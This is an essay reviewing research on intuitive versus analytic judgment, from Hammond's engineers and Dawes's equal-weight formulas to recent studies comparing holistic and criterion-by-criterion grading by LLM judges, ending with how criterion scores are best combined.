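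The design addresses a flaw in much of the earlier research, which compared people's intuitions with the output of a correct formula. Intuition could at best tie, because the formula defined the right answer. In this study, the engineers had to write their own formulas, which could be wrong.

The evidence supported the first claim fairly well. More analytic tasks tended to produce more analytic thinking in 19 of the 21 engineers, with an average correlation of 0.51.

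The results for accuracy were mixed. On capacity, most engineers came close to the predicted order, with formulas ahead of bar graphs and bar graphs ahead of films, but 11 of 20 still did better with the films or the graphs than with their own formula. On safety, no clear order emerged, and 11 of 21 did better with the films or the graphs than with their own formula. The prediction failed on beauty, where 18 of the 21 engineers were most accurate with a formula. Hogarth cites the 1987 version of this study as support for matching the method to the task, but the beauty results contradict that idea.

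Hammond and colleagues attribute the surprise to the kind of formulas the engineers wrote. One engineer had expected to have "zero" confidence in his answer. With no theory of beauty to draw on, 15 of them added up features such as color and vegetation, usually giving them different weights. The citizens' judgments followed almost the same pattern. Because the features overlapped heavily, the exact weights made little difference. The engineers had probably also been adding up the features when they watched the films, but they did so unevenly from one road to the next, whereas a formula treats every road alike. Once the researchers corrected for inconsistency, the formulas' lead on beauty was no longer statistically significant.

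Fourteen of the citizens had watched the films and rated each road's features, and the formulas combined those ratings. A rubric for essays also relies on people to judge the features it combines. But these citizens also belonged to the group whose verdicts set the standard. If their liking for a road influenced how they rated its color and vegetation, this halo effect would have made the formulas look better than they were.

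The engineers' mistakes matched the theory's prediction about errors. One engineer meant to give some safety features a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, so the features he considered least important dominated the result. His answers correlated only 0.07 with the accident rates. Another put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula and got a correlation of −0.57. Correcting that and a smaller mistake raised the correlation to 0.88 and moved him from last place to first. Similar mistakes in the beauty formulas did almost no harm.

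The fixed order of the sessions may have helped the formulas, since the engineers had already judged the same roads twice by the time they came to them. The researchers chose this order because an earlier experiment had found that explicit analysis influences later intuitive judgments, but not the reverse. If that holds generally, a marker who scores the criteria first can't then give an independent holistic grade.

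Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) reject the theory's basic contrast between intuitive and deliberate judgment. They argue that both follow rules, often the same ones, and that the real question is how people select a rule. The beauty results fit this view fairly well, since the engineers seem to have used one rule in both conditions and applied it more consistently on paper.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

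The jam tasters were novices, whereas people who evaluate essays or operations usually have years of practice. Psychologists long disagreed about how much such practice improves judgment. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the disagreement to differences in which experts they had studied. Researchers on decision making had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, and found their judgment poor. Cognitive psychologists had studied experts in stable subjects, such as physics, and found their performance impressive.

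Shanteau's review found expertise in livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, among others. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and court judges did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. The experts who did well tended to judge things that stay constant, and to work on repetitive, fairly predictable problems where they got feedback.

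*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reduced such lists to two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Feeling confident is no substitute for these conditions, because intuitions that come from skill feel the same as those that come from a misleading shortcut. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein studying its successes, and they were surprised by how much they agreed.

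Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The cues became the basis of a training program for new nurses. So experts who can't give reasons on request may still reveal their criteria when questioned patiently about specific cases, and those criteria may be better than the textbook's.

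Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them himself and his hunches appeared to be correct.

### Whether analysis would do better

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions establish only whether an expert's intuition is good, not whether explicit criteria would do worse, because analysis can improve on excellent intuition and can fail to improve on poor intuition.

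The same conditions often favor both explicit criteria and holistic judgment. Shanteau's list of task features that go with good expert performance includes predictability, feedback, and problems that people can break into parts and analyze objectively. A grain inspector may judge reliably because grain has stable, measurable properties, which would also make good criteria. When cues are weak and outcomes are hard to predict, statistical formulas tend to beat experts, but the formulas are often wrong too.

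Hogarth asks separately how biased intuition is on a given task and how hard the task is to analyze. A shopper can estimate a grocery bill by adding up the prices or by noticing that the cart looks a little fuller than usual. Adding gives the exact total unless the shopper makes a mistake. A glance is never exact, but it should be close if the cart is a good guide to the bill. Hogarth expects analysis to do better where intuition is badly biased and the right method is easy, as when someone measures an optical illusion with a ruler. He expects intuition to do better where it has little bias and analysis is hard. He makes no prediction where intuition is badly biased and analysis is also hard. Nobody had tested the scheme as a whole when he proposed it.

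Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) point out in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* that slow thinking can help people check their first answer if they know the relevant rule. People who don't know the rule may only apply faulty reasoning more carefully.

### Predictions for essays, surgery, legal drafting and code

Essays have nearly every feature in the intuition column of Hammond's table. A marker takes in argument, evidence and style together, these qualities overlap, and there is no agreed rule for combining them. Hammond's theory therefore implies that holistic grades will be more accurate. Wilson and Schooler's second study suggests that scoring many features first should push grades towards the middle. The engineers' beauty formulas, however, suggest that adding up separately perceived qualities will give steadier grades with few drawbacks. Kahneman and Klein's conditions also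 give reason to doubt the markers, who seldom learn that a grade was wrong and so may be more confident than skilled.

In **surgery**, the better method should depend on which aspect of performance is being judged. A checklist suits required steps, because an examiner can observe separately whether the surgeon completed each one. A global rating should better capture smoothness and control, which the examiner perceives as a whole during the operation. Examiners who operate have also had quick feedback on some matters, such as bleeding, and slow or no feedback on others, such as how patients fare a year later. Their ratings should therefore be better at identifying skilled technique than at predicting long-term results.

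In **legal drafting**, explicit criteria should work well for checking whether a contract defines its terms, uses them consistently and includes the required clauses, because a reader can check each of these separately. Lawyers may not find out for years whether a clause will survive a dispute, and most clauses never reach a court, so even senior lawyers have little chance to learn from their mistakes. The theories give no strong reason to trust either criteria or holistic judgment on that question. The poor record of court judges on Shanteau's list doesn't settle how well lawyers judge drafts, since expertise has to be assessed task by task, as *Expertise of Court Judges* (Dalgleish and a co-author, 2010) argues.

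Code comes closest to the analysis column. Programmers can divide it into parts and run tests that report failures within seconds. That quick feedback should also train good intuitions, so the theories predict that experienced programmers will judge correctness well and that explicit checks will do at least as well. Criteria should have a smaller advantage in judging whether other people will be able to maintain the code, because that question is vaguer and takes longer to answer. If analytic scoring goes wrong on code, the theory of errors predicts a few very large mistakes, such as full marks for a program that passes every listed test but fails on the first input outside the list.

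## Scoring one criterion at a time

Research on intuition and analysis gives conflicting predictions about how best to grade essays. In direct comparisons of holistic and analytic scoring, mostly with LLM judges, scoring each criterion separately has seldom done better.

In principle, separate scores have two advantages. They make a judge look at features that a quick impression would miss, and they provide several measurements to average instead of one. How much averaging helps depends on how independent the scores are. Suppose a judge gives $k$ scores, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of the errors correlate at $r$. The error in the average then has variance

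$$\sigma^2 \cdot \frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

When five scores have unrelated errors, the error in their average has a fifth of the variance of a single score's error. If the errors correlate at 0.8, as they might under a strong halo effect, the figure is 84%.

### Halo effects in human grading

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after reviewing ratings of the same men for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability. The ratings were "very highly correlated and very evenly correlated". The evenness was suspicious because real traits should correlate to different degrees.

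Later accounts mostly attributed the effect to how raters think. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, argue that the scoring form can produce the same pattern. They studied a large writing test in Western Australia, where markers scored students' stories on several criteria and tended to give each story similar scores on all of them. The rubric was a grid, as most are, with the same number of levels for every criterion.

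One way a grid can make scores on different criteria artificially similar is by giving every criterion the same number of levels. Markers can distinguish more levels on some criteria than on others. Where the grid has too many, they have to invent differences, and may just repeat a score they have already given or rely on their overall impression. Where it has too few, they can't record differences they see.

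The descriptions in a grid also tend to overlap. In the Western Australian rubric, a story reached level 2 for form if it had a beginning and a complication, and level 2 for organization if it had two or more connected ideas. A story with a beginning and a complication almost certainly has two connected ideas, so a marker who gives it level 2 for form has little choice about giving it level 2 for organization.

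High correlations alone don't prove a halo effect, because a student who organizes a story well probably also has better ideas. Changing the rubric is a better test. Humphry and Heldsinger redesigned theirs so that each criterion had its own number of levels, based on the differences markers could see in that aspect of the writing. They report that this substantially reduced the problem, which suggests that the original grid had caused much of it.

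Better scores on separate criteria don't necessarily produce a better overall grade than holistic grading does. Humphry and Heldsinger leave that question to later research, and they found surprisingly few experiments on the validity of rubrics. In one experiment they describe, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) had people grade a piece of writing once with a rubric and once without. Even with the rubric, the graders responded to the mechanics of the writing rather than its content.

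### One grade or many scores

LLM judges are easier to test than people, because the same judge can grade an essay by both methods without remembering its first attempt. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of instructing a judge:

- Single rubric: the judge gets the whole rubric in one prompt and returns one grade.
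- Criteria tree: a model breaks the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
- List of items: the judge marks each required item as present or absent in a separate request, and a program adds up the marks.
- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before the judge uses it.
- Prompt optimization: a program rewords the instructions repeatedly to reduce errors on practice examples.

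They tested these methods with five models on four sets of work that experts had already graded. One set had 235 school essays, another had several hundred AI responses to harmful requests, and the other two came from biology.

Dev and colleagues recommend a single rubric as the default method, but their headline result mainly shows the benefit of a better model. The 9 to 25 percentage point drop in error that they attribute to a single rubric comes from comparing the five models with weaker judges that also used one. It does not compare a single rubric with separate criteria.

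Dev and colleagues compared the single rubric with the criteria tree on the essays and the harmful requests. The table gives the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts' grade, as a fraction of the scale. On the essays' six-point scale, an error of 0.12 is a little over half a point.

| Judge | Essays, single rubric | Essays, criteria tree | Harmful requests, single rubric | Harmful requests, criteria tree |
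|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

The tree did worse in all ten comparisons. On the essays, it raised three judges' error by about 30%, while the margins of error overlapped for the other two. On the harmful requests, it raised every judge's error by at least 70%.

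The kind of verdict may explain the larger gap. Three people judged whether each response carried out the harmful request, and the expert grade was the sum of their verdicts, from 0 to 3, which is close to a single yes-or-no question. A weighted sum of nine sub-scores can easily fall in the middle of the scale when the correct grade is at one end.

The essay result is weak evidence against separate scoring in general. The experts graded each essay holistically, which puts analytic scores at a disadvantage, and the single-rubric judge used the experts' own rubric word for word. The tree's criteria came from a model and its weights from 85 synthetic examples, so poor criteria or weights could have caused the extra error. Dev and colleagues suspect the method fitted the synthetic examples too closely. The judges were also older models that don't reason before answering, because the researchers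 excluded reasoning models as more expensive, slower and less reproducible.

Metaprompting, which rewrites the rubric without splitting the grade, made little difference on the essays for most judges, but it raised GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests from 0.098 to 0.436.

In a small pilot, three administrative assistants graded 141 of the essays after a short training exercise. Their average error was 0.159, higher than GPT-4.1's 0.134 with the single rubric on the full set. Grading 47 essays cost about $300 with an assistant and $0.19 with the model.

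In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's holistic grades with human holistic grades, and its score on each criterion with human scores on that criterion. This avoided holding analytic scores to a holistic standard. The judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, graded essays from three school assignments. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the essays identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

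With the original rubrics and a separate request for each criterion, agreement was higher on a criterion than on the holistic grade in only 5 of 26 cases. But the holistic prompts included 10 to 18 graded example essays, while the criterion prompts had none. When both kinds of prompt had three examples, agreement was higher on the criterion in 10 of 26 cases, 8 of them with GPT-4o.

Five of those eight were on one assignment, whose holistic rubric requires graders to weigh many things at once. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helps when the holistic instructions are complicated, and may only add complexity when they are simple. Llama's results on the same assignment don't fit this explanation, because it agreed with people more on the holistic grade than on any of the five criteria.

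Huynh and colleagues also tested the judges on answers to written instructions, such as a request for a letter of about 250 words. Experts had graded each answer from 1 to 5 overall and answered yes-or-no questions about its parts. This comparison is fairer than the one on essays, because both methods cover the same requirements. The judges' holistic grades agreed better with people, at 0.536 against 0.464 for GPT-4o and 0.470 against 0.445 for Llama, even though instructions usually divide into parts that a judge can check, which should favor criteria. The scales may account for some of the gap, because yes-or-no answers produce many ties. Huynh and colleagues point out that a simple share of yes answers gives every part equal weight, regardless of its importance.

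### One request or several

A developer who splits a rubric can send the judge all the criteria in one request or make a separate request for each. Separate requests should weaken the halo effect, because the judge can't see the scores it has already given.

Using a separate request for each question sometimes made a large difference for the judges that Huynh and colleagues tested. When GPT-4o answered all the questions about an instruction in one request, its agreement with people fell from 0.464 to 0.167, and Llama's fell from 0.445 to 0.166. Both models became strongly biased towards answering yes. On the essays, the effect was smaller and less consistent. Separate requests were significantly better for Llama on 11 of 13 criteria, but for GPT-4o they were better on 6 and worse on 4.

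Dev and colleagues found that the benefit of marking items separately depended on the size of the judge. On one of the biology benchmarks, it lowered the error of the three smaller models, most of all for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 0.263 to 0.155), but slightly raised the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that smaller models may struggle to apply many criteria at once. But most of these differences were within the margin of error, and on the other biology benchmark a single rubric was better for all five models.

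If that explanation is right, separate requests should matter less as judges improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three newer models in September 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model judged 1,021 pieces of work twice, giving about 5,000 verdicts each time. In one run it saw a single criterion per request, and in the other it saw the whole rubric and gave a verdict on each criterion. The comparison isolates the effect of separating the requests, because neither run involved a holistic grade.

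The work came from nine sets, including chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies and essays by language learners, giving 27 comparisons. In 16 of them the two methods were at parity, which Rao and Callison-Burch define as an accuracy difference reliably within 5 percentage points. Seven were inconclusive, and four showed a significant difference. On the learner essays, Luna and Gemini were each about 6 points more accurate when judging the whole rubric at once. Using a separate request for each criterion was better for Luna on answers to general questions (5.3 points) and for Gemini on assistant replies (4.5 points). After correction for the number of tests, only the two essay gains clearly remained.

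Even with those gains, the judges matched human scores much less often than human raters did. Luna matched the human score on 14% of the essay verdicts with separate requests and 20% with the whole rubric, while Gemini's rate rose from 30% to 36%. A human rater matched the other raters' average 51% of the time. Both models graded more harshly than people did, Luna by more than a full level, and giving them the whole rubric made them a little more lenient. It also lowered Luna's match rate on one trait, cohesion, from 45% to 33%.

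Luna's verdicts differed between the two runs 24% of the time, compared with 14% when an identical whole-rubric request was repeated. The method therefore affected individual verdicts, but it made little difference to overall accuracy except on the learner essays.

These results suggest that capable judges no longer need a separate request for each criterion on most kinds of work. The evidence is indirect, because Rao and Callison-Burch used different prompts and mostly different tasks from Huynh and colleagues. Their two runs were also eight days apart, so a provider could have changed a model in between.

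Scoring each criterion in a separate request took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini. Most of the expense is in the reasoning and explanations that a model writes for each criterion, whether it scores them separately or together.

However, separating the requests may not remove the halo effect, because a judge can form the same overall impression each time it rereads the essay. In the essay study by Huynh and colleagues, the rankings from a judge's separate criterion scores agreed with its own holistic rankings at 0.69 to 0.86, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for human graders. Huynh and colleagues think the models applied a consistent standard of essay quality, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern. The human figures may also be lower because different people gave the two kinds of score, using somewhat different criteria.

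### Checklists for doubtful cases

Separate criteria might be worth using only when a judge is unsure. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight models. Each judge first evaluated a case ten times without a checklist. If its verdicts varied by more than a set amount, it received a checklist written by GPT-4o, answered each item, and then used the answers to guide a holistic verdict.

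The researchers tried six ways of writing the checklists with each of eight judges, for 48 combinations. When judges had to choose the better of two responses, using checklists selectively improved results significantly in 20 of the 48, all involving the same four judges, including GPT-4o. When judges scored single responses from 1 to 5, none of the 48 combinations improved significantly.

The quality of the human verdicts may explain part of this difference. Human annotators agreed on more than 90% of the paired responses. The expert scores for single responses were much less consistent, with correlations of 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. The sample was also smaller, with 250 scored responses compared with 885 pairs, so a real improvement would have been harder to detect. These scores come from the same collection of instructions that Huynh and colleagues used, where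 splitting the judgment didn't help either.

A checklist can also lead a judge to require things the task doesn't. One task was to identify the programming language of a short piece of code. The experts gave the response 5 out of 5, and so did a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, without a checklist. The checklist included whether the response identified a particular function as characteristic of C and whether it recognized the syntax as typical of C-style languages. With the checklist, the model's score fell below the experts'. A response that only names the right language completes the task but fails both items.

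Furuhashi and colleagues looked for harmful items, meaning those whose removal brought a judge closer to the human verdict, and read the ones with the largest effects. More than 85% seemed to be reasonable criteria, and 77% of those overlapped with criteria that people had written. Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that the human evaluations were inconsistent, but the experts may instead have considered the same criteria and given some of them very little weight.

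### Clearer criteria and agreement with people

Judges may also misread a reasonable criterion because its wording is ambiguous. A developer might take disagreement among several judges as a sign of ambiguity and rewrite the criterion. Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment* in October 2026, using five judges from three companies.

They first had a model divide each rubric into small criteria and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most often. The model then rewrote those criteria, using the cases where the judges had disagreed and the judges' reasons. They never gave it human scores. As a control, they had it rewrite the same number of other criteria in the same way. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before starting the evaluation.

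On news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the control criteria left it almost unchanged at 0.572, so the choice of which criteria to rewrite mattered. But agreement with human experts did not improve. Kendall's tau changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or a small loss is possible.

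On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement rose enough to count as an effect under the rules set in advance. The medical test was weak because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of cases. On all three sets of work, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed criteria than after rewriting the control criteria, though each difference could be due to chance.

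Han and Kim's explanation is that disagreement shows where a criterion has several readings, but not which reading the human experts used. Rewriting the criterion can therefore lead all the judges to adopt the same wrong reading. For example, a criterion for summaries might ask for "the important information" without saying whether background counts. If the rewrite excludes background but the experts had included it, the judges will agree more with one another and less with the experts.

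The judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested also agreed more with one another than with the human labels, on all seven sets of work that used graded scales. This was true whether the judges saw one criterion at a time or the whole rubric.

Some errors occur when a model understands a response correctly but gives it the wrong score. One of the medical criteria was met only if a response did not ask the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check on a response made up entirely of such questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Wording the criterion positively might have prevented the mistake. Developers can find mistakes like this by testing each criterion on a few obvious cases.

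Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, then settling what those criteria mean with a small set of human scores or the graders' original instructions. They did not test this combination.

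## Combining criterion scores into a verdict

Even accurate criterion scores must be combined before they show which piece of work is better. A person can look over the scores and make a judgment, or an aggregation rule can calculate the result. Psychologists have compared the two methods since at least the 1950s, mostly in diagnosis, hiring and admissions. The rule has usually done as well as the person or better, even when it was a plain sum. Sums work less well when one fault should outweigh everything else, or when nobody has decided how much each criterion counts.

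### Formulas and experts

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) call the two ways of combining information clinical and mechanical. In the clinical method, someone thinks the information over and reaches a judgment, perhaps after talking to colleagues. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed the early comparisons and concluded that formulas predicted better than trained clinicians. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) could find no study in which clinicians had predicted better than formulas from the same codable information.

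Later reviews found a smaller advantage. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical judgment. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies. In most of the others, the two methods were about equally accurate.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and what later happened.

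| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The formulas' lead may still be smaller than it looks for some outcomes, because it disappeared for two of the five under the most cautious estimate of how well the formulas would work on new people. In one small study, faculty ratings of 38 students predicted later achievement better than the formula did (correlations of 0.74 and 0.54), but the faculty had seen a measure of achievement that the formula left out.

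Most of these formulas combined test scores, grades and similar records, whereas a rubric combines people's impressions of a piece of work. A 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes, is closer to a rubric. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored several features of each biopsy, then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations ran in the wrong direction. A formula that combined the same doctors' feature scores did predict survival.

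So the doctors had noticed the signs that mattered but lost the information when they combined them. The comparison was a little unfair to the doctors, because they were rating severity while the researchers fitted the formula to survival times, but a severity rating unrelated to survival isn't much use.

### Why a sum can beat the judge who supplied the scores

Kuncel and colleagues explain the results with the *lens model*, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It breaks a judge's accuracy into parts:

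- $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the available information predicts the outcome.
- $G$ is how closely the judge's usual weights reproduce that best sum.
- $R_s$ is how consistently the judge applies those usual weights from one case to the next.

If the judge knows nothing useful beyond what a weighted sum can capture, the correlation between judgment and outcome is

$$r = R_e \times G \times R_s$$

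Suppose the best formula would reach an accuracy of 0.6, the judge's usual weights are nearly right ($G = 0.9$), and the judge is moderately consistent ($R_s = 0.7$). The judge's accuracy is then 0.38. A formula that applies the judge's usual weights every time gets 0.54. In this example, most of the loss comes from the judge treating similar cases differently.

Inconsistency could help if the judge departed from the usual weights for good reasons. For example, an interviewer might rightly decide that one applicant's work history deserves extra weight. The full equation has a term for this kind of insight, and Kuncel and colleagues report that it is typically zero or very small.

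The model predicts that a formula built from a judge's past decisions should outperform that judge. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, and it has worked in most of the studies that Dawes reviews. For example, it worked for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who were distinguishing neurosis from psychosis. Bank loan officers seemed to be an exception, because they identified future bankruptcies with 74% accuracy and the formulas built from their decisions reached only 72%. But some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after another researcher rescaled them, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they copied. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right 80% of the time.

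Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then asked whether the judges' weights contributed anything. They built thousands of formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each weight, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favor. They put all the measures on a common scale, since adding a raw exam score in the hundreds to a grade average out of 4 would give the grades almost no effect on the total. The table shows each method's correlation with the outcome.

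| What was predicted | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
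| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

In the studies Dawes reviewed, random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better than either. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining it into a judgment. Weights fitted to past outcomes beat equal weights only for the psychiatric diagnoses, where the researchers had 861 patients and 11 scores. Dawes estimates that fitting weights is worthwhile only with at least 15 to 20 cases per measure. A developer with 12 criteria and 50 graded examples has far fewer than that and would probably do better with equal weights.

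Averaging also reduces the errors in the criterion scores themselves, but only up to a limit. Rearranging the earlier formula for the error in an average shows where the limit lies:

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

Adding criteria reduces only the part of the error variance that the criteria don't share, so the correlation between their errors, $r$, limits how much it can help. If the errors correlate at 0.6, as a halo effect might cause, the variance of the average score is 0.68σ² with five criteria and 0.62σ² with twenty, and no number of criteria will bring it below 0.60σ². If the correlation comes from one judge's halo effect, adding a second judge can reduce the variance far more than adding fifteen criteria. Averaging two judges whose errors are independent, each scoring the original five criteria, halves the variance to 0.34σ².

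Splitting a numerical estimate into parts works differently, because the parts are usually multiplied and their errors accumulate. For example, someone might estimate a country's yearly coffee consumption from its population, the share of people who drink coffee and the amount each drinker consumes. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found in *Judgmental decomposition* that such splitting made estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made them less accurate on other problems.

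The way errors combine may explain this. If people are typically wrong by a factor of 2 on each of three parts, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. That is much better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 100, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of 2.

### How much the weights matter

Equal weights do well because different weightings often produce nearly the same ranking. Take two criteria, X and Y, with scores on a common scale. One rubric counts Y twice and the other counts X twice. If the scores on X and Y correlate at $c$, the two totals correlate at

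$$\frac{4 + 5c}{5 + 4c}$$

Dawes gives the case of unrelated criteria, where the totals correlate at 0.80. When the criteria correlate at 0.6, the totals correlate at 0.95, so the choice of weights makes little difference. But the weights matter a great deal when the criteria are negatively correlated. The totals correlate at only 0.50 when the correlation between the criteria is −0.5, and not at all when it is −0.8.

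Criteria are most likely to conflict among the best candidates. In a large pile of discharge letters, a careful doctor's letter may be both more complete and clearer than a careless one's. Once someone has thrown out the letters that are poor in every way, the rest tend to be stronger on one criterion and weaker on another, like the short readable draft and the long thorough one that tied at 20. Equal weights are therefore safer for ranking a large, varied group than for choosing between two finalists.

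Separating the scores from the weights can still help people who disagree. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said were better at stopping a person from firing back. Civil liberties groups objected that the new bullets caused worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts and argued for a particular bullet. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked the experts to rate the available bullets only on those points.

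The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the existing one and less risk of injury, and the city council adopted it. Most bullets were worse than some other bullet on every criterion, and the procedure helped mainly by removing these from the dispute. Any sensible weighting would have picked one of the remaining eight, so the choice of weights mattered less than it might have.

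### Scoring first and judging last

A compromise is to score the criteria separately and then let the judge form an overall impression. Kahneman used this method in 1955, as a 21-year-old lieutenant redesigning the Israeli army's interviews with new recruits. According to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011), interviewers had previously chatted with each recruit for fifteen minutes and then decided where to send them, with miserable results.

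Kahneman had the interviewers ask detailed factual questions and score six traits instead of relying on an overall judgment. UBS's *Daniel Kahneman* recounts that they closed their eyes and wrote down an overall evaluation only after scoring the traits. The recruiter Clennett reports that the sum of the trait scores predicted soldiers' performance far better than the old overall judgment had. Kahneman later wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that the new closing judgment did about as well as the sum.

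That is good evidence for the new interview but weaker evidence for either way of combining the scores, because the questions had changed too. The same is true of the wider research on structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by a set scheme. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett and colleagues, 2022) estimates a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Some of that difference must come from asking better questions.

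*Making decisions from an interview* (2000) used a large database of structured interviews in which interviewers had rated candidates on several dimensions and also given a global judgment. A formula that combined the dimension ratings predicted the outcome better than the global judgment did, but using both was more accurate than using either alone. Interviewers had apparently picked up something that the dimensions missed. The overall impression should therefore be one more score in the sum and should not override the others.

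Kahneman and two co-authors later adapted the method for business decisions such as acquisitions, calling it the *mediating assessments protocol*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* compares a strategic option to a job candidate. A team lists the points that matter, assesses each one separately, and discusses the option as a whole only after completing all the assessments. Kahneman said a main purpose was "to delay intuition", according to the NZ Herald. The argument for the protocol draws on the hiring research, so its strength depends on how closely buying a company resembles hiring someone.

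Doing the analysis first can influence the overall judgment that follows, as it did with Hammond's engineers. In studies that Dawes describes, couples recorded how often they made love and how often they argued. The frequency of lovemaking minus the frequency of arguments correlated with their happiness ratings at 0.40 in one study and 0.81 in another. Dawes suggests that the second correlation was higher because those couples rated their happiness after keeping the record. One participant decided to divorce after seeing the numbers.

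Evaluation methods are harder to test when people judge the quality of the work itself rather than predict a later outcome. In *Comparing Holistic and Disaggregated Ratings in the Evaluation of Scientific Presentations*, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) found that raters who scored separate criteria agreed with one another more than raters who gave a single overall rating. This favors summing criterion scores on reliability, but it can't show which method was better at identifying the best talks.

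### One flaw against many merits

Adding criterion scores lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. That is reasonable for conciseness and collegiality in a discharge letter, but not for the wrong dose of a blood thinner. On a rubric of ten equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, a letter that fails only on the dose scores 9, while a safe letter that loses two points for clumsy passages scores 8.

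Raising the dose criterion's weight guarantees that no combination of merits outweighs a wrong dose only if that weight exceeds the other nine combined. This leaves less than half the scale for differences among safe letters. A *gate* avoids this problem by failing any letter that fails the critical criterion and using the sum to rank only the letters that pass.

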